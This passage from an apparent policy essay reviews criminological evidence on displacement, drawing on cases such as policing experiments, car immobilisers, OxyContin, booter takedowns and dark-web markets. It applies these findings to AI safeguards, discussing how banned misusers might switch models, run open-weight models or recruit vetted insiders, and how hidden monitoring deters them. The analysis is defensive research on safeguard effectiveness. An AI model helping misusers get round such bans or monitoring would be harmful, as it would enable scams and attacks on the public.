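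The study has other weaknesses. It had no comparison sites, so the researchers had to estimate background trends from emergency calls across the city. They also dropped a third site, chosen for its burglaries, because the police did not carry out the plan there consistently. Burglars might have moved more readily, since they don't depend on a known street corner where customers can find them. Finally, some offenders were in jail for much of the study, which probably reduced crime in the rings as well, whereas someone whose account is closed can still go elsewhere.

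### Bogotá

In 2016 the city of Bogotá ran a much larger test on 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. It randomly assigned them to receive extra policing, better municipal services, both or neither. The services included repairing street lights and collecting rubbish. For eight months, police increased their patrols on 756 of the segments from 92 minutes a day to 169.

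*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found no significant reduction in crime. Its estimates suggested that crime fell modestly on the treated streets but that some crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. The study could rule out a total reduction of more than 2%. *Micro Places*, a summary from CEBCP, a research centre on policing, reports that the displacement was within 250 metres of the treated streets.

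Blattman, Green and colleagues' 2019 working paper of the same title estimates that the two programmes together prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets in eight months. Across the city, reported crime rose by about 800, or 2%, with property crimes up by 990 and violent crimes down by 177. None of these totals differed significantly from zero, but the difference between property crime and violent crime did. The researchers suggest that a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and will try another, whereas someone who doesn't hit anyone in a moment of rage may not want to later.

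If the treated streets lost 100 crimes and the city gained 800, nearby streets must have gained about 900. Displacement alone can hardly explain that, because the treated streets lost only 100 crimes that could have moved. Much of the increase may be noise. The experiment gives strong evidence that the programmes did not reduce crime much overall, and weaker evidence about how much crime they moved.

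It also exposes a problem with earlier research. According to Blattman and colleagues, the typical study of hot spots policing has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Bogotá had almost 78,000 other street segments within 250 metres of the experimental ones. If 900 extra crimes were spread across those segments, there would be about one for every 86 segments in eight months. A small study would have almost no chance of detecting that increase, even though it would outweigh the whole benefit several times over. Blattman and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies, even taken together, could not rule out large harmful effects on nearby streets.

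They also cite research in which offenders went elsewhere. When Mexican authorities stepped up enforcement against drug trafficking, the trade moved to neighbouring municipalities. When police in India set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, the drivers took other routes. In both cases, the offenders still had the same reason to offend.

The strength of the measures may explain part of the contrast between Jersey City and Bogotá. Jersey City put nine officers into one small area, while Bogotá added 77 minutes of patrol a day to each street. On the 75 Bogotá segments that got both extra patrols and better services, reported crime fell by 45.6%, according to CEBCP. Blattman and colleagues treated this result with caution in their working paper, because so few segments got both and those happened to have more crime at the start. The kind of crime probably mattered too, since a street market needs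 a place where buyers know to come, while a pickpocket can work almost any busy road.

I would not use either city's results to predict the other's. The Bogotá study is the better guide to total crime, because it was far larger and used random assignment. The Jersey City study is more informative about what individual offenders did, because the researchers asked them.

### Beyond the next street

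Researchers usually look for displaced crime near the treated area because offenders prefer places they know, so they can mistake a move farther away for a reduction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders may move to a jurisdiction whose data researchers can't get, or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. In most of the studies in these reviews, a burglar's switch to online scams would appear as a reduction in crime.

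The finding that crime seldom spills into adjacent blocks is weak evidence of how often a banned user goes to a competitor, because distance hardly matters online. Someone whose account is closed can open another company's website in seconds, and that company may be in a different country and share no data with the first.

The studies also tend to be short. Hodgkinson, Saville and Andresen (2020) criticise the evidence for diffusion for this reason in *The Diffusion of Detriment*. Short studies can miss offenders who wait. CREST found that offenders typically changed the timing of their crimes when they thought extra patrols were temporary. An AI misuser might likewise wait several months for a more capable open-weight model, and a study that ended before its release would count him as having given up.

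Changes of method, target and offender matter most for AI, and researchers know far less about them than about changes of place. A user who rewords a blocked request, for example, has changed method. Guerette and Bowers had only 49 observations about method, compared with 272 about place. They found displacement in 11 of the 49, or 22%. Those 49 aren't a random sample of all such cases, and even if they were, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

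CREST's review has the same gap. Of the 38 studies that found displacement, 28 found that crime had moved to another place, while only one found that offenders had switched targets. Few studies have asked whether new offenders replace old ones. The breakdown of Guerette and Bowers's results has no row for this, and CREST found only one case, the one at the port of Rotterdam. Criminology therefore offers almost no basis for estimating how often another gang takes over when an AI company bans a gang of scammers.

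## What decides whether a blocked offender gives up or finds another way?

Average displacement rates combine barriers that removed most of a problem with barriers that only moved it. Knowing how the two kinds differ helps predict what someone will do when an AI company closes his account. Criminologists have proposed several explanations, which can be tested against well-documented cases from outside AI, such as car immobilisers and airport metal detectors.

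### From fixed motives to weighed choices

If everybody removed their locks, alarms and other security tomorrow, crime would surely rise. The criminologist Nick Tilley uses this thought experiment to argue that if removing security increases crime, adding security must be able to reduce it. His argument defeats the strict version of the older "hydraulic" view, in which barriers only move crime around, like water in a pipe that is pushed down in one place and rises in another. However, it can't be used to estimate how much crime any particular lock prevents.

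Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke's 1987 theory assumes that offenders make rational choices. Each kind of crime has its own opportunities, costs and benefits, which they called its "choice-structuring properties". A burglar who can no longer get into houses might consider robbing people in the street, but he would have to confront his victims, and he may have chosen burglary to avoid that. According to Hesseling's *Displacement* (1994), a review of the research, offenders are most likely to switch when they already know the other targets, or when the new crime shares these properties with the old one.

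In 1993, John Eck proposed a hypothesis he called familiarity decay. Offenders get to know the areas around their homes and workplaces and the routes between them. The further an opportunity is from these places, the less likely offenders are to take it, because they would have to search for targets and wouldn't know the risks.

Bennett and Wright (1984) asked burglars what they did when something prevented a burglary. Only 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. This is hard to reconcile with the hydraulic view, but burglars who gave up for the day could have tried again later, so the share who eventually did may have been much higher than 43%.

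A single inequality can express most of these ideas. Let *s* be what a crime is worth to an offender after he allows for its effort and risk, and let *d* be how much less the best substitute is worth to him. Finding or learning the substitute has a one-off cost, *F*, and he expects to use it *n* times. If he weighed everything up, he would switch when

*n*(*s* − *d*) > *F*

Suppose a scam is worth 10 units to a fraudster, a substitute is worth 6, and learning to use the substitute costs 100. Someone who plans five more scams would gain only 30 by switching, before the cost of learning, so he gives up. A gang that plans a thousand would gain 6,000, so it switches. If each substitute scam lost 1 unit instead, neither would switch, however many scams they had planned.

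The hydraulic view implies that the left side is always larger. Familiarity decay means that *F* grows as the substitute becomes less familiar. Clarke and Weisburd explain diffusion of benefits through deterrence and discouragement, which both increase *d* by making the alternatives look riskier or less rewarding too. Few offenders make this calculation, and they act on their beliefs about a barrier, which may be wrong. But the inequality helps explain why the same barrier can stop one person and barely delay another.

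### Domestic gas and engine immobilisers

The best-known evidence against the hydraulic view, that blocked offenders simply find another way, concerns suicide. In 1963, domestic gas containing carbon monoxide accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The carbon monoxide gradually disappeared from the public supply, and suicides by gas had almost ended by 1975. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reported that the annual number of suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over those years, while suicide continued to increase in most other European countries.

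These figures allow a rough estimate of displacement. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the 5,714 suicides in 1963, or about 2,300, which leaves about 3,400 by other methods. Even if all 3,693 suicides in 1975 were by other methods, that is an increase of fewer than 300, or at most about twelve for every hundred gas suicides that disappeared. Some of that increase might have happened anyway.

The national total combines groups with different trends. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that from 1960 to 1971, gas suicides fell among both sexes and at every age. Suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups, and in certain groups the rise seemed to offset the fall in gas suicides. The effect also looked smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that other forms of suicide had risen there at the same time as the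 gas changed, but not because of it. The comparison with the rest of Europe makes that plausible but doesn't rule out some substitution.

Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should also prevent crimes. The case shows that a strong motive doesn't guarantee displacement. But a professional fraudster may be more likely to keep looking for another way, because the desire for income continues, while a suicidal crisis may pass.

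Cars offer a closer parallel to ordinary crime. An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so thieves can't hot-wire it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Because the rule depended on a car's build date, not its theft risk, *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) could compare cars made before and after the change. It used Dutch theft records for 24 models from 1995 to 2008 and adjusted for differences between models, ages and years.

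Estimates in an earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) imply that an immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by about 51%, and that the risk for older cars without one rose by about 30%, though the second estimate was imprecise. That version reports the changes as 72% and 26%, which are approximations taken from a logarithmic scale. The published version puts the reduction in theft at 40% after allowing for displacement to unprotected cars.

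Thieves could still steal the keys from a house or a restaurant coat rack, or haul the car away on a truck. Both methods took more time and risk than hot-wiring, and only a minority of thieves seem to have used them. It took thieves about ten years to find a way to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. Van Ours and Vollaard also found no sign that thieves switched to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft was falling throughout.

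The immobiliser was about twice as effective in the two cheapest classes of car as in the others. For executive cars, the most expensive class, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that professionals stole expensive cars to sell, while cheap cars attracted joyriders and people who wanted a way home after a night out. They suggest that these casual thieves gave up easily. A joyrider gets little from any one car and isn't running a business, so a modest obstacle is enough to stop him.

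The researchers warn that the result may depend on the rule covering all new cars. Thieves could still take older cars, but fewer of those remained each year as owners scrapped them. In the United States, where federal law did not require the device, only about a third of cars had one 20 years after it came on the market, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands.

American car theft fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group without them. That comparison would exaggerate the benefit if thieves had switched to the unprotected group, but thefts also fell nationally, so most did not simply move to other cars. American legislation had encouraged manufacturers to protect high-risk vehicles, so partial coverage may work well when it includes the targets thieves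 most want.

### OxyContin and airport security

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years.

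Over the same four years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared American states in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* to find out whether the new pill was responsible. If the pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Heroin death rates and their trends were almost identical in states with high and low misuse before 2010, but began to diverge the year after the new pill arrived. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The researchers estimate that the pill may account for as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found that it had no effect on the total number of overdose deaths.

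Other researchers have objected that heroin use began to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight increase in deaths from 2007, but they point out that this doesn't explain the sharp change in 2010. They got similar results when they left out Florida, which had cracked down on clinics that prescribed opioids too freely, and when they accounted for other state policies. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. These results are strong evidence that the barrier itself caused the displacement, which few of the policing studies could establish.

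Relatively few people may have needed to switch. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey in which 153 OxyContin users described how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had gone to heroin, which makes about 35 people, or 23% of the sample. Only 3% said they had stopped taking drugs altogether. In the formula for net harm, *m*, the share who move, was modest, but *r*, the harm that followed each move, was large enough to cancel the benefit. (Here the users themselves bore most of that harm.)

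Heroin was a close substitute for prescription opioids. It was chemically similar and often cheaper, and dealers already sold it. People who depended on OxyContin also faced the barrier every day, so they had many chances to look for a way around it.

Terrorists have strong motives of another kind. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test whether each type of attack rose or fell when governments introduced a new measure. Their model allowed a change in one type to affect the others. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and seizures of buildings with hostages inside. Fortifying embassies reduced these seizures but increased assassinations in the long run.

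In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders gave an explanation close to the rational choice view. He said that terrorist groups, like businesses, have limited resources, and that they turn to similar kinds of attack when one kind becomes more expensive.

A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of research on crime programmes, the review found roughly six fewer hijackings and seven more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, with no significant change overall. The database still rates airport screening as "promising" because the rating is based only on hijackings.

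Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so the evidence is thinner than five studies might suggest. The harm could also have changed even if the number of attacks stayed roughly constant. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when attackers switched from protected buildings to people, there may have been fewer incidents but more human suffering.

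### LoJack, hidden and advertised

LoJack, a small anti-theft radio transmitter hidden in a car, had quite different side effects in two countries, apparently because thieves in one of them knew which cars had it. When the owner reports a theft, the transmitter is switched on remotely and trackers follow its signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had LoJack.

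LoJack doesn't make any particular car harder to steal, so if thefts fall after it arrives in a city, either thieves have become warier of cars in general or the police have caught more of them. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was available, and more modestly in the rest of the state. Those cities had one fewer theft a year for every three devices. According to the NBER's summary of their work, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), theft fell by 50% in Boston and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived. Other crimes barely changed, so the thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary.

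Buyers of LoJack received less than a tenth of its benefit, and other car owners got the rest. LoJack also led police in Los Angeles to 53 workshops that were dismantling stolen cars for parts, so the reduction in theft came partly from arrests and raids, not just from thieves' uncertainty about which cars were protected.

In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack trackers in certain new models in only four states. Its dealers advertised this, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurance records from 1999 to 2004 to measure how theft changed after each model joined the scheme. The protected cars became 48% less likely to be stolen, which meant 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by 22 a year in states outside the scheme, so displacement offset 18%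 of the reduction.

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models in the protected states. Many of them probably stole cars for parts, and a buyer who needs a door for a Ford can't use one from a Volkswagen. For these thieves, the same model in another state was a better substitute than a different model on the same street. Most studies of displacement have checked only the surrounding streets, and doing so here would have shown no displacement.

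Mexico and the United States differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. But immobilisers offer some further evidence that visibility matters. Thieves couldn't see an immobiliser, though they could guess from a car's number plate or model whether it had one. In the Netherlands, cars built just before immobilisers became standard had lower theft rates than older ones, perhaps because they looked almost the same as protected cars. Visible protection can still prevent many thefts, since more than four-fifths of the reduction in Mexico was not displaced.

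### The port of Rotterdam

Sometimes offenders respond to a barrier by recruiting the people who operate it. Rotterdam, Europe's largest port, is a major entry point for cocaine. Between 1994 and 2019, inspectors increased the share of cargo they checked from 0.1% to 0.5%. The port also automated much of its work and introduced biometric passes. In 2021 the Dutch government announced another €524 million to fight organised crime nationwide.

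For *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam*, Kassa and Costa (2025) reviewed court cases and interviewed five experts. They concluded that better detection had made inside help more important to traffickers. Some customs officers offered their services or let traffickers persuade them. Others faced threats, sometimes after taking a first payment. In the most serious cases, a member of the criminal network held the official post. Kassa and Costa worry that stronger barriers are making the trade more violent while demand for cocaine stays the same.

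About one in seven port workers said that criminals had approached them at least once, according to NL Times' *Organized crime increasingly target Rotterdam port workers* (2017). This figure came from the first study of its kind, so there is no earlier figure to show how much the tighter security had contributed to these approaches.

It is also unclear whether less cocaine now gets through. Seizures rose as detection improved, then declined from 2024. Kassa and Costa suggest that traffickers have changed their hiding places and routes, and GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, also interprets falling seizures at Europe's big ports as adaptation. They may well be right, but seizures would also fall if traffickers had sent less cocaine. Rotterdam is therefore poor evidence of how a barrier affects the total amount of crime, though it is good evidence that a barrier can change who takes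 part.

### What separates the cases

Four conditions explain much of why some of these barriers reduced harm and others moved it: how strong the offender's motive was, how close the best substitute was, whether offenders could see the barrier, and how much the barrier covered. The entries on motive are partly guesswork, since none of the studies measured motive directly.

| Barrier | Motive | Closest substitute | Visible? | Coverage | Result |
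|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic gas, Britain | Strong, but may pass | Other methods | Unclear | Eventually almost complete | Large reduction |
| Immobilisers, Netherlands | Weak for joyriders, strong for professionals | Older cars, stolen keys | Partly | All new cars | Large reduction, some displacement |
| New OxyContin pill | Strong and recurring | Heroin | Yes | One brand | No change in overdose deaths |
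| Metal detectors | Strong | Other kinds of attack | Yes | Airports | Fewer hijackings, more of other attacks |
| LoJack, United States | Mostly profit | Other cars, which might have it too | No | Some cars | Reduction beyond protected cars |
| LoJack, Mexico | Mostly profit | Same models in other states | Yes | Some Fords in four states | Reduction, 18% displaced |
| Port security, Rotterdam | Strong profit | Insiders, other ports | Yes | One port | More corruption, total unknown |

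Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as these became well known partly because their results were striking. Nor does the fact that people found another way show that their motive was strong. Few motives are stronger than the one in the gas case, yet most of the reduction lasted. The closeness of the substitute probably matters more than motive. If a substitute is bad enough that *d* exceeds *s* in the inequality, nobody switches to it, however often they expect to offend.

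For AI, how close a substitute is depends on the task. A scammer who mainly needs translation has plenty of alternatives. An attacker who relies on a model to find flaws in well-defended software may have few, and whether another model is good enough depends on which models are available at the time. Moving between chatbots requires almost no new skill, so *F* is close to zero for anyone who can open an account elsewhere. It is higher for someone who has to set up and run an open-weight model, unless somebody else does it for him. Suppliers also respond to barriers. Alpert and colleagues cite research on methamphetamine, where controls on ingredients worked only briefly because producers switched to ingredients the law didn't cover.

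The motives of AI misusers vary at least as much as those of car thieves. The Cambodian scam network that OpenAI described worked like a business, and its managers had reason to look for a new tool because they could use it for thousands of messages. Somebody who asks a dangerous question on a whim has no such reason to persist. Their requests may look the same, and nobody knows how many blocked users belong to each group.

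A ban is obvious to the person banned, but monitoring is mostly hidden, which gives it some of the advantages of LoJack in the United States. A misuser who believes that any company might be reading his requests won't feel safe just because he has switched companies. He will have less reason to worry if he can run a model on his own computer and be sure that nobody is watching, much as a Mexican thief could be sure that a Ford in the next state had no LoJack. Researchers would need to find out what misusers believe about monitoring, and could reasonably start with interviews like those with the burglars.

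AI safeguards compare worst with the successful cases on coverage. A single company's safeguards resemble Ford's arrangement in Mexico more than the European rule on immobilisers, because they protect some products and leave close equivalents unprotected. In the Netherlands, displacement to older cars shrank as owners scrapped them, but downloaded models don't wear out, and developers keep releasing better ones. An old model may become less useful for attacking software as defenders improve, but it will translate scam messages as well as before.

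Judging by Rotterdam, misusers might exploit access tiers by bribing or threatening vetted users, as well as by hacking their accounts. Wider coverage could make this worse, because an insider is worth more when there are fewer other ways in.

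## What happens when barriers go up online?

An online offender can go elsewhere just by typing another address. If distance and unfamiliarity stop burglars from moving on, online barriers should displace far more crime than locks and patrols do.

Police forces and internet companies have closed many illegal services and hateful communities, and researchers have tracked what the users did next. Their findings partly support this worry. Many users seem not to have looked for a substitute, even when one was easy to reach. But in the drug trade, at least, the heaviest users were the most likely to move, and total activity usually recovered within weeks.

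### Attack-for-hire websites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters carry out these attacks for subscribers, who typically pay $10 to $20 a month and need almost no skill. Many subscribers are young, and some just want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied how the number of attacks changed when police intervened. They used records from decoy computers, which log the victims when attackers try to enlist the decoys, and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods when the actual number was well below that.

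*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and more data sources to study a larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American authorities seized another 13 addresses the following May.

The table combines the two studies. Data on the actions up to 2018 come from Collier and colleagues. The last column is the size of each fall multiplied by its length, so a 50% fall lasting four weeks counts as two weeks' worth of attacks.

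| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
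| US authorities seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | About 0 |

Even the most effective of these actions prevented only about 8% of a year's attacks. That may still be a good result for a few weeks of police work, but the effect is mostly temporary.

The estimates could also be too high. Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events in the news, and this method can attribute a coincidental dip to police action. Vu and colleagues note that attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, and treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic data from internet providers, also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures.

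Coincidence is less likely to be the full explanation because the effects differed between countries. The 2018 seizures had no detectable effect on attacks in France, where many customers probably used French-language booters that the FBI had not seized. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands for four weeks. Collier and colleagues presume the increase was revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

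### Where the booters' customers went

Before December 2018, three large booters and many small ones shared the market. The FBI closed two of the large ones, and as trade recovered, the third ended up with about 60% of it. Some of the smaller booters couldn't handle the influx of new customers and stopped working properly.

Some attackers also changed their method. The decoys record only attacks that bounce traffic off other people's machines. From March 2019 the number of those attacks levelled off, but the attack totals on the booters' own websites kept growing. Collier and colleagues think booters were moving to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic to the victim directly. The decoy data alone would have made this change look like a lasting reduction.

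Twenty-five of the 48 booters that lost their web addresses in December 2022 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police targeted in May 2023 also returned. RIPE Labs' *DDoS Hide and Seek* reports that one booter seized in 2018 had registered a spare address in advance, and that this address was among the world's million most popular websites three days after the seizure.

Customers were slower to return than the booter sites. Vu and colleagues found that the revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, although most had kept nearly the same name. A popular directory of booters had shut down, and booters were disappearing from search results. The police page that replaced the seized sites recorded visits from about 650,000 internet addresses, three-quarters of which appeared at only one of the sites. Most of these visitors may not have known of another booter,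 or may not have cared enough to try one, even though others were easy to reach.

Yet the number of attacks recovered within six weeks. The two biggest booters survived the seizures but grew no faster than before, and the recovery came from small new sites. The data can't show whether the old customers found these sites or new customers took their place.

A small inconvenience can put off many customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the PayPal customers of one large booter, vDOS, switched to paying in Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the other 89% may have found another booter that still took PayPal, so the figure doesn't measure how many people stopped attacking. vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

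Warnings may have worked better than closures at keeping newcomers out. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Many customers had believed that booters were legal, so the adverts removed one justification for using them.

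The agency later set up fake booters, which drew about 7,000 visits in the two months around the December 2022 seizures and warned people who registered. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes the larger aim as undermining trust, because customers who worry that the police run the next booter have less reason to look for one. A fake substitute can therefore make real ones less attractive, whereas most barriers affect only the service they block.

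### Dark-web drug markets

Dark-web markets are websites where people use anonymising software to buy mostly drugs, usually with Bitcoin. These markets often close without warning, because police seize them or the administrators run off with customers' money. Bitcoin payments leave a public record, so researchers can see how trade responds to the closures.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examined 24 market closures between 2011 and 2019. Total trade across all the markets took nine days to recover on average, and recovered within three days in half the cases. The researchers also estimated how many regular users would have kept trading if the market had stayed open. Five days after a closure, the number trading elsewhere was 85% of that estimate. About two-thirds of the people who moved chose the same new market, usually the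 biggest one.

People who moved traded more than people who didn't. On the market that closed, the median amount traded was $263 for movers and $74 for the rest. The averages were $2,725 and $476, raised by a few very large traders. The median mover's total trade across all markets was about ten times larger, but that total includes trade after the closure, so the gap is partly due to movers continuing to trade.

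If half of a market's users moved and half quit, and their trade differed as much as those averages, the movers would take about 85% of the trade with them. The formula for net harm given earlier treats every misuser as equally harmful. If they are not, *m* has to be the share of harm that the movers had been doing, which may be much larger than their share of the misusers.

A study of drug dealers seems at first to contradict all this. In November 2014, Operation Onymous, an international police action, closed several markets, including Silk Road 2. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) looked for the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets. They found just 6% of them on the two large surviving markets after four weeks, and 8% after twelve. A quarter of the dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets had also stopped after four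 weeks, though dealers' accounts tend to be short-lived anyway.

Sales on the surviving markets also dipped, which suggests that fear of the police had spread beyond the markets they raided. But after about nine weeks sales began to climb, and they soon reached roughly twice their level before the operation. Prices hardly changed. The markets had already been growing quickly, so the doubling doesn't mean that the operation increased sales. Sales might have grown even more without it.

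Dealers changing their names may explain much of the gap between 85% and 8%. ElBahrawy and colleagues followed Bitcoin wallets, while Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed the names dealers used, allowing for small differences in spelling, so their study would count a dealer who started again under a new name as having quit. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* has the same problem. It reports 627 fewer vendor names after Operation Onymous and 910 fewer after Evolution, by then the largest market, closed the next year, but some of those vendors may have kept selling under new names.

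Dealers are reluctant to change their names because buyers choose them by reputation, but a police operation in 2017 gave them a reason to. The FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market at the time, without announcing it. Many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days, collecting users' messages and addresses, then closed it and announced the operation.

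van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced the 220 vendors who joined the forum of another market, Dream Market, that July and August. They could link 131 of them to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, and about a third of those had changed their username, their encryption key or both. The other 89 had no history that anyone could find. Some were probably beginners, but others may have thrown away years of good reviews in order to disappear. Only 2% of the 220 had come from Hansa alone. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so this doesn't establish that its vendors quit, but van Wegberg and Verburgh think the infiltration frightened people in a way that ordinary closures had not.

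Arrests may also frighten people more than closures do, especially small dealers. INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web* (2023) reports that after American police arrested major dealers on Silk Road 2, transactions there fell by 39% and the number of remaining vendors by 56%, compared with two markets that police had left alone. The underlying study, *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024), reports that the arrests deterred small vendors most. The comparison could exaggerate the effect, because every dealer who moved from Silk Road 2 to one of the other markets would widen the gap between them without reducing the drug trade.

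Familiarity matters online as it does on the street, but it gives less protection against displacement because people often know several markets already. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* found that vendors of stolen data moved between markets along much the same paths before and after a police operation, so they could follow others instead of exploring. The drug trade has survived too. Archetyp, a more recent market, had over half a million active users when European police closed it, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

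### Banned communities

Reddit, a website of thousands of user-run forums, long allowed forums devoted to hatred. In 2015 it began to ban forums whose members harassed people while the moderators did nothing, a policy described in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018). One of the largest forums banned was r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit closed that June.

*Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) summarises earlier research on what happened after Reddit banned a forum. Many members set up copies, which Reddit quickly banned as well, and some left Reddit altogether. Those who stayed used less hate speech than before, so the ban did more than move the same abuse to other forums.

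The result excludes the people who left, who may have been the most committed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each wrote ten hateful posts a month. After a ban, 70 stay and write five each, while 30 leave for a website that tolerates them. Total hate speech would return to its old level if each of the 30 wrote about 22 posts a month. That increase is large, but conceivable for people who now spend their time only with each other. But posts on an obscure website reach fewer people who never wanted to see them, so the harm could fall even if the number of posts did not.

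A community with its own website is harder to close. Vu and colleagues mention a forum devoted to hate and harassment that several technology companies tried to force offline in late 2022, but which recovered after a few months. Reddit could delete each copy of r/fatpeoplehate because they were all on its own site, whereas these companies could only refuse to provide services to the forum, and other suppliers were available.

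### From websites to AI models

If people who misuse AI behave like drug traders, a ban will stop many casual misusers but few serious ones. A company that closes 1,000 accounts and sees 700 of the users give up may therefore have prevented much less than 70% of the harm. Vu and colleagues argue that turning booting from a mass-market crime into a problem of skilled individuals would be a real success. The same is true of AI misuse when the harm comes from large numbers of amateurs, but much less so when one skilled person could cause a disaster.

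Finding another chatbot is easier than finding another booter (a website that sells denial-of-service attacks). Rival AI companies advertise, appear at the top of search results and often let people start for free. A scammer who changes companies doesn't lose his reputation the way a drug dealer who moves does, because his victims never knew which model he used. The delay that made many booter customers give up will therefore be shorter for people switching chatbots.

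However, a rival AI company usually doesn't want a banned scammer either. When a booter shuts down, its customers can buy attacks from any other booter, but a scammer who moves to another mainstream AI company may be monitored and banned again, as Reddit's users were when they set up copies of their banned forum. How much this helps depends on whether the companies are about equally strict, since the scammer needs to find only one that is more lenient.

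The effects of single police operations wore off in weeks, but AI companies can ban people every day. Britain's adverts suppressed the growth in attacks for as long as they ran, and Reddit kept deleting the copies. Sustained efforts may therefore work better than occasional crackdowns, though neither case involved a determined criminal business.

Two differences make it risky to generalize further from these cases. First, booters and drug markets need servers, web addresses and ways for customers to find them, and the police can attack all of these repeatedly. Someone misusing a downloaded model needs none of them, so such attacks would not disrupt him even for the six weeks that booters took to recover.

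The other difference, which favours safeguards, is that a substitute model may be much less capable than the one a misuser has lost. One booter's attack is much like another's, and a drug buyer can get the same product from a different dealer, so when the number of attacks or sales recovered, most of the harm did too. With a weaker model, a misuser could make as many attempts as before but succeed in fewer of them. A count of attempts would then show no benefit from the safeguard, even if it had prevented a good deal of harm.

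## What have criminals done since AI companies tightened their safeguards?

Users of open cybercrime forums found it harder to get help with crime from the leading chatbots after late 2024. Some switched to weaker models they could run on their own computers, while others kept using the leading models for ordinary programming. Skilled hackers seem to have had less trouble. The evidence comes from forum posts, banned accounts and logs that criminals left behind, none of which shows how many people gave up.

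### Nearly 98,000 forum threads

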